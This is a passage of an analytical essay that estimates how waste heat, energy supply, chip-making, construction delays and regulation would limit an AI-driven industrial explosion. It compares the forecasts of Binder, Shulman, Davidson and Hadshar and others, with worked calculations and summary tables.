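The top row is impossible, because no power grid could generate the energy used to build it in half an hour. In the middle row, a ceiling ten times higher would allow only about five more weeks of growth. Davidson and Hadshar roughly calculate that the robot population would be doubling in less than a day before it reached the most Earth could hold. Under the table's assumptions, this requires the growth rate to double at least once every two doublings of the robot population. If it took three, power use would exceed the total sunlight reaching Earth before the doubling time fell to a day.

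### Binder's input-output estimates

Binder bases his forecast on input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. He combines these with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces workers with robots and computers and changes nothing else. After allowing for costlier mining and construction delays, it gives a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means doubling every 9 to 14 months. If people consumed part of the output, the economy would double in one to two years. Part 3 then drops things only human workers need, such as offices, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and brings back older methods that needed more labour and less equipment. This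 raises the rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months.

The maximum growth rate depends heavily on the energy source. In Part 4's comparison, which is based on the set-up in Part 3, the maximum is 1.15 a year with today's mix of fuels (a doubling time of about 7 months) and 0.48 a year if the economy runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms (about 17 months).

Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If growth then continued at the maximum rate, power use would reach 600 terawatts about eight years after full automation if the power came from today's fuels, or ten years if it came from solar.

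Carbon dioxide would be a bigger problem than waste heat for the economy that burned fuel. At 600 terawatts with today's energy mix, it would emit about 1,100 billion tonnes a year. The IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45 °C, so each year's emissions would warm it by about half a degree. Oil would run short earlier, since Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves.

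The solar economy would warm the planet by about 0.3 °C at 600 terawatts. If it kept growing at 0.48 a year, it would run out of land about five years later, at about 6,000 terawatts and roughly 3 °C of warming. So whichever energy source the economy uses, Binder's forecasts remain possible for about a decade and heat is not the first limit.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. The heat calculation has the same weakness, because removing a reason for doubt doesn't show that anyone will build the factories.

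### Shulman's economy at a million watts per person

Shulman describes a much faster and larger expansion in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He thinks the energy supply could eventually double about once a month. The best solar panels already generate the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year, and he expects another tenfold improvement like those that cut the price of panels from $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. Binder's more detailed design, which could double in 13 to 23 days, supports his energy estimate. Neither has shown that robots and chips could multiply as fast.

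Shulman also names heat release as a limit on Earth. He supposes the economy might capture 10,000 to 20,000 terawatts, or 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere. That would give each person alive about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 AI workers as efficient as a human brain.

If fusion or fission supplied 10,000 terawatts, the eventual warming would be:

10¹⁶ watts ÷ (5.9 × 10¹⁴ watts per degree) = 17 °C

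An economy using 20,000 terawatts would release two-thirds of the waste heat needed to cause a runaway greenhouse. If power use doubled every month, it would rise from today's level to 10,000 terawatts in nine months, and only about 0.3 to 1 °C of the resulting warming would have appeared by then.

Generating the same amount of power from sunlight collected on Earth would add far less heat. At a good site, panels that are 40 percent efficient deliver about 80 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, so 10,000 terawatts would need 125 million square kilometres, or five-sixths of the world's land area. Most of the panels would have to float, as Shulman suggests. The open ocean already absorbs more than nine-tenths of the sunlight that hits it, so floating panels would add little to the heat it absorbs. But they would shade about a third of the sea, which would greatly affect marine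 life and probably rainfall. Shulman accepts that a rich society might prefer to keep the oceans empty and move its industry into space.

His picture of daily life doesn't depend on reaching 10,000 terawatts. A ceiling of 1,000 terawatts would still give each person enough power for about 6,000 AI workers as energy-efficient as the human brain.

Heat could matter sooner in a single country. Shulman expects that if the United States restricted construction, a place like the United Arab Emirates might allow it and become enormously rich. The Emirates have the area of a square about 290 kilometres on a side. With a steady wind and heat mixing through the lowest kilometre of air, they could release roughly 5 terawatts before air crossing the country warmed by 3 °C. That is about thirty times their current energy use, which leaves room for about five doublings. Seawater cooling and deeper mixing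 would raise the limit, but a small country could not host an industrial explosion for long without moving much of it abroad.

### Dyson swarms within a few years

Epoch AI describes a common claim that the world will have nanotechnology, Dyson swarms and near-light-speed spacecraft a few years after AI research is automated. As an example, it quotes Ajeya Cotra, who makes a narrower claim. She expects AI systems to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two into the process, and she doesn't mention Dyson swarms.

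Inventing a technology takes little energy, and building one fast spacecraft need not take much either. Accelerating a one-tonne craft to 90 percent of the speed of light takes at least 1.2 × 10²⁰ joules, about ten weeks of the world's present energy use. An economy thirty times larger could supply that in a few days, though a real launch would need much more than this minimum. If the launch equipment were in space, its waste heat would never reach Earth. Heat therefore gives little reason to doubt Cotra's claim, which depends much more on how hard the engineering is.

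Capturing the Sun's whole output with a Dyson swarm takes 44 doublings from today's power use, so finishing in three years would require power use to double every 25 days from the start. Binder's solar grid could just about double that fast, but robots, chips and spacecraft would have to as well. Growth would also have to move off Earth after about four months, when power use passed 600 terawatts. Dismantling Mercury for the original heavy collectors would take about 1,400 years at a surface temperature of 2,000 K. The heat limits allow a swarm in close to a few years only if it uses very light collectors made from asteroids, and nobody has designed the factories for that.

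| Forecast | Doubling time | Time to reach 600 terawatts | Effect of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software takeoff | – | Never reached | Almost none |
| Davidson and Hadshar, human workers directed by AI | Tenfold output in a few years | Never reached | At most 0.3 °C of warming |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robots, then nanotechnology | A year, falling to weeks or days | About 6 years | Could end growth on Earth just as it became fastest |
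| Binder, today's fuels | 7 months | About 8 years | Smaller than the effect of carbon dioxide |
| Binder, solar | 17 months | About 10 years | 0.3 °C, rising to about 3 °C when land runs out |
| Shulman | One to a few months | 5 to 15 months | 17 °C or more at 10,000 terawatts, unless the power is sunlight collected on Earth |
| Dyson swarm in three years | 25 days | 4 months | Rules out the heavy Mercury design |

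### Moving industry into space

An economy that reached Earth's ceiling could keep growing in orbit, but rockets heat the planet too. Launching a kilogram on a Starship burns about 330 megajoules of methane, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat in the atmosphere. If a government set aside 100 terawatts for launches, which would warm the world by about 0.17 °C, then:

10¹⁴ watts ÷ (3.3 × 10⁸ joules per kilogram) = 300,000 kilograms a second

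That is about 10 billion tonnes a year, nearly as much cargo as the world's ships carry. Lifting that much would take two Starship launches every second. The rockets would burn about twenty times as much methane as the world's gas fields produce, so most of it would have to be made from carbon dioxide and water. Making methane that way takes about twice the energy that burning it releases, so the heat would roughly double unless the power came from sunlight collected on Earth.

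Launching computers can still reduce the heat released on Earth. SpaceX's planned AI1 satellite would provide about 70 watts of computing per kilogram. A fusion-powered data centre on the ground doing the same work would release as much heat as the launch in about 55 days, so a satellite that runs for longer than that would reduce the total. Launching ten billion tonnes of these satellites a year would add about 700 terawatts of computing in orbit annually, and they could send their results to Earth by radio with almost no heat.

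The advantage disappears if the fleet grows too quickly. While a fleet keeps doubling, the heat from its launches is a fixed share of the power it uses:

launch heat ÷ power in orbit = 0.69 × 55 days ÷ doubling time

If the fleet of orbiting computers doubled every year, the heat launches release on Earth would equal about a tenth of the fleet's power use. If it doubled every month, launch heat would be about a quarter more than the fleet's power use, so moving the computers to space would heat Earth more than leaving them on the ground. Launch heat would then exceed a 100-terawatt allowance once the fleet used about 80 terawatts.

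Launching a small industry that builds the rest from material already in space would avoid this limit. Sending up a million tonnes of factories would release about as much heat as the world's energy use does in five hours. Lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than 3 megajoules, and the waste heat stays there. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much solar energy and room to shed heat as Earth does. The time needed to use that capacity depends on how soon factories in space could make their own chips, robots and radiators instead of relying on parts launched from Earth.

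### What would stop growth first

Today, the obstacle is the electricity supply. According to Scientific American, power infrastructure is the most immediate limit on AI data centres, ahead of money and chips. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* argues that the United States could technically build the gas wells, pipelines and power stations AI needs over the next few years, and that the main barriers are institutions and regulations.

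Permits would slow growth less if many places could host it. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would be so profitable that some government would allow it. Shulman makes a similar case and adds that no country would want its rivals' industry to grow a hundredfold while its own stood still. Both arguments suggest that permits would delay the early doublings and affect where they happened, but probably wouldn't prevent them.

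Chip-making could be a longer obstacle. Using 100 terawatts for computing would take about 40 billion chips like Nvidia's Rubin. At ten million AI chips a year, a round figure that Shulman uses, making them would take 4,000 years. If output doubled every year, it would take about twelve. Shulman notes that the chip maker TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. If it had spent all its revenue on more equipment, it could have doubled in size in about a year. The true time would be longer, because TSMC also has to buy materials and its older machines would cost more to replace than their book value.

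Binder is less worried. Commenting as djbinder, he wrote that chip factories are too small a share of the necessary equipment to hold back the whole economy, although he hadn't investigated in detail. His own figures give some reason for caution, because fast growth most penalises equipment that takes a long time to use as much energy as went into building it. In today's economy, that takes about 235 days for a semiconductor plant, compared with 38 days for an aluminium plant.

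Construction delays matter more the faster an economy grows. In a simple model from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, each unit of equipment produces new equipment at a rate *a*, but the new equipment starts working only after a delay *L*. The growth rate *g* is then:

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

| Doubling time with no delay | With a one-month delay | With a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 7 months |
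| 13 days | 27 days | 10 weeks |

An economy that could double in 13 days would take ten weeks if new factories took six months to start work. On the ground, its coolers would add only hours to the doubling time. In space, where every machine needs radiators, heat and delay could slow growth by similar amounts. Radiators that shed 90 watts per kilogram would lengthen a 13-day doubling time to 20 days.

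Some jobs might also resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that such "weak links" would moderate a growth explosion, because output also depends on the slowest-improving tasks. Binder replies that the people freed from other work could do the remaining jobs. If one task in 20 still needed people, he says, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers.

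Twentyfold growth would bring power use to about 400 terawatts, below the 600 that would cause 1 °C of warming. If only one task in 100 needed people, the economy could grow a hundredfold and use 2,000 terawatts, but heat from fusion would become a problem before it got that large. The labor and heat limits coincide when about one task in 30 still needs people.

People might also choose a lower ceiling. Factories would still work in a world 1 °C warmer, so any limit at that level has to come from a law or a treaty. If governments allowed only 0.1 °C of warming from waste heat, the limit would be about 60 terawatts, less than two doublings from today's energy use. Shulman suggests giving each country a heat quota, perhaps in proportion to its population. If 600 terawatts were shared equally, each person would get about 73 kilowatts, thirty times today's average.

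Binder expects competitive pressure to defeat bans on robots, and such a treaty would face the same pressure, because a country that cheated would grow faster while its waste heat spread to everyone. Shulman has some hope that the great powers could agree to slow down, perhaps doubling the economy every year instead of every month, if they could first reduce their fear of falling behind militarily.

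| Power use on Earth | Doublings from today | What would probably limit growth first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 terawatts | 0 | Power supply and permits |
| 20–100 terawatts | Up to 2 | Chip factories, robots and construction delays, or oil if the economy still burns it |
| 100–600 terawatts | 2 to 5 | Construction delays, jobs that still need people, scarce minerals, and heat in the most crowded industrial regions |
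| 600–6,000 terawatts | 5 to 8 | Heat, with fusion or fission; land, with solar |
| 6,000–30,000 terawatts | 8 to 11 | Heat, unless panels cover much of the ocean |
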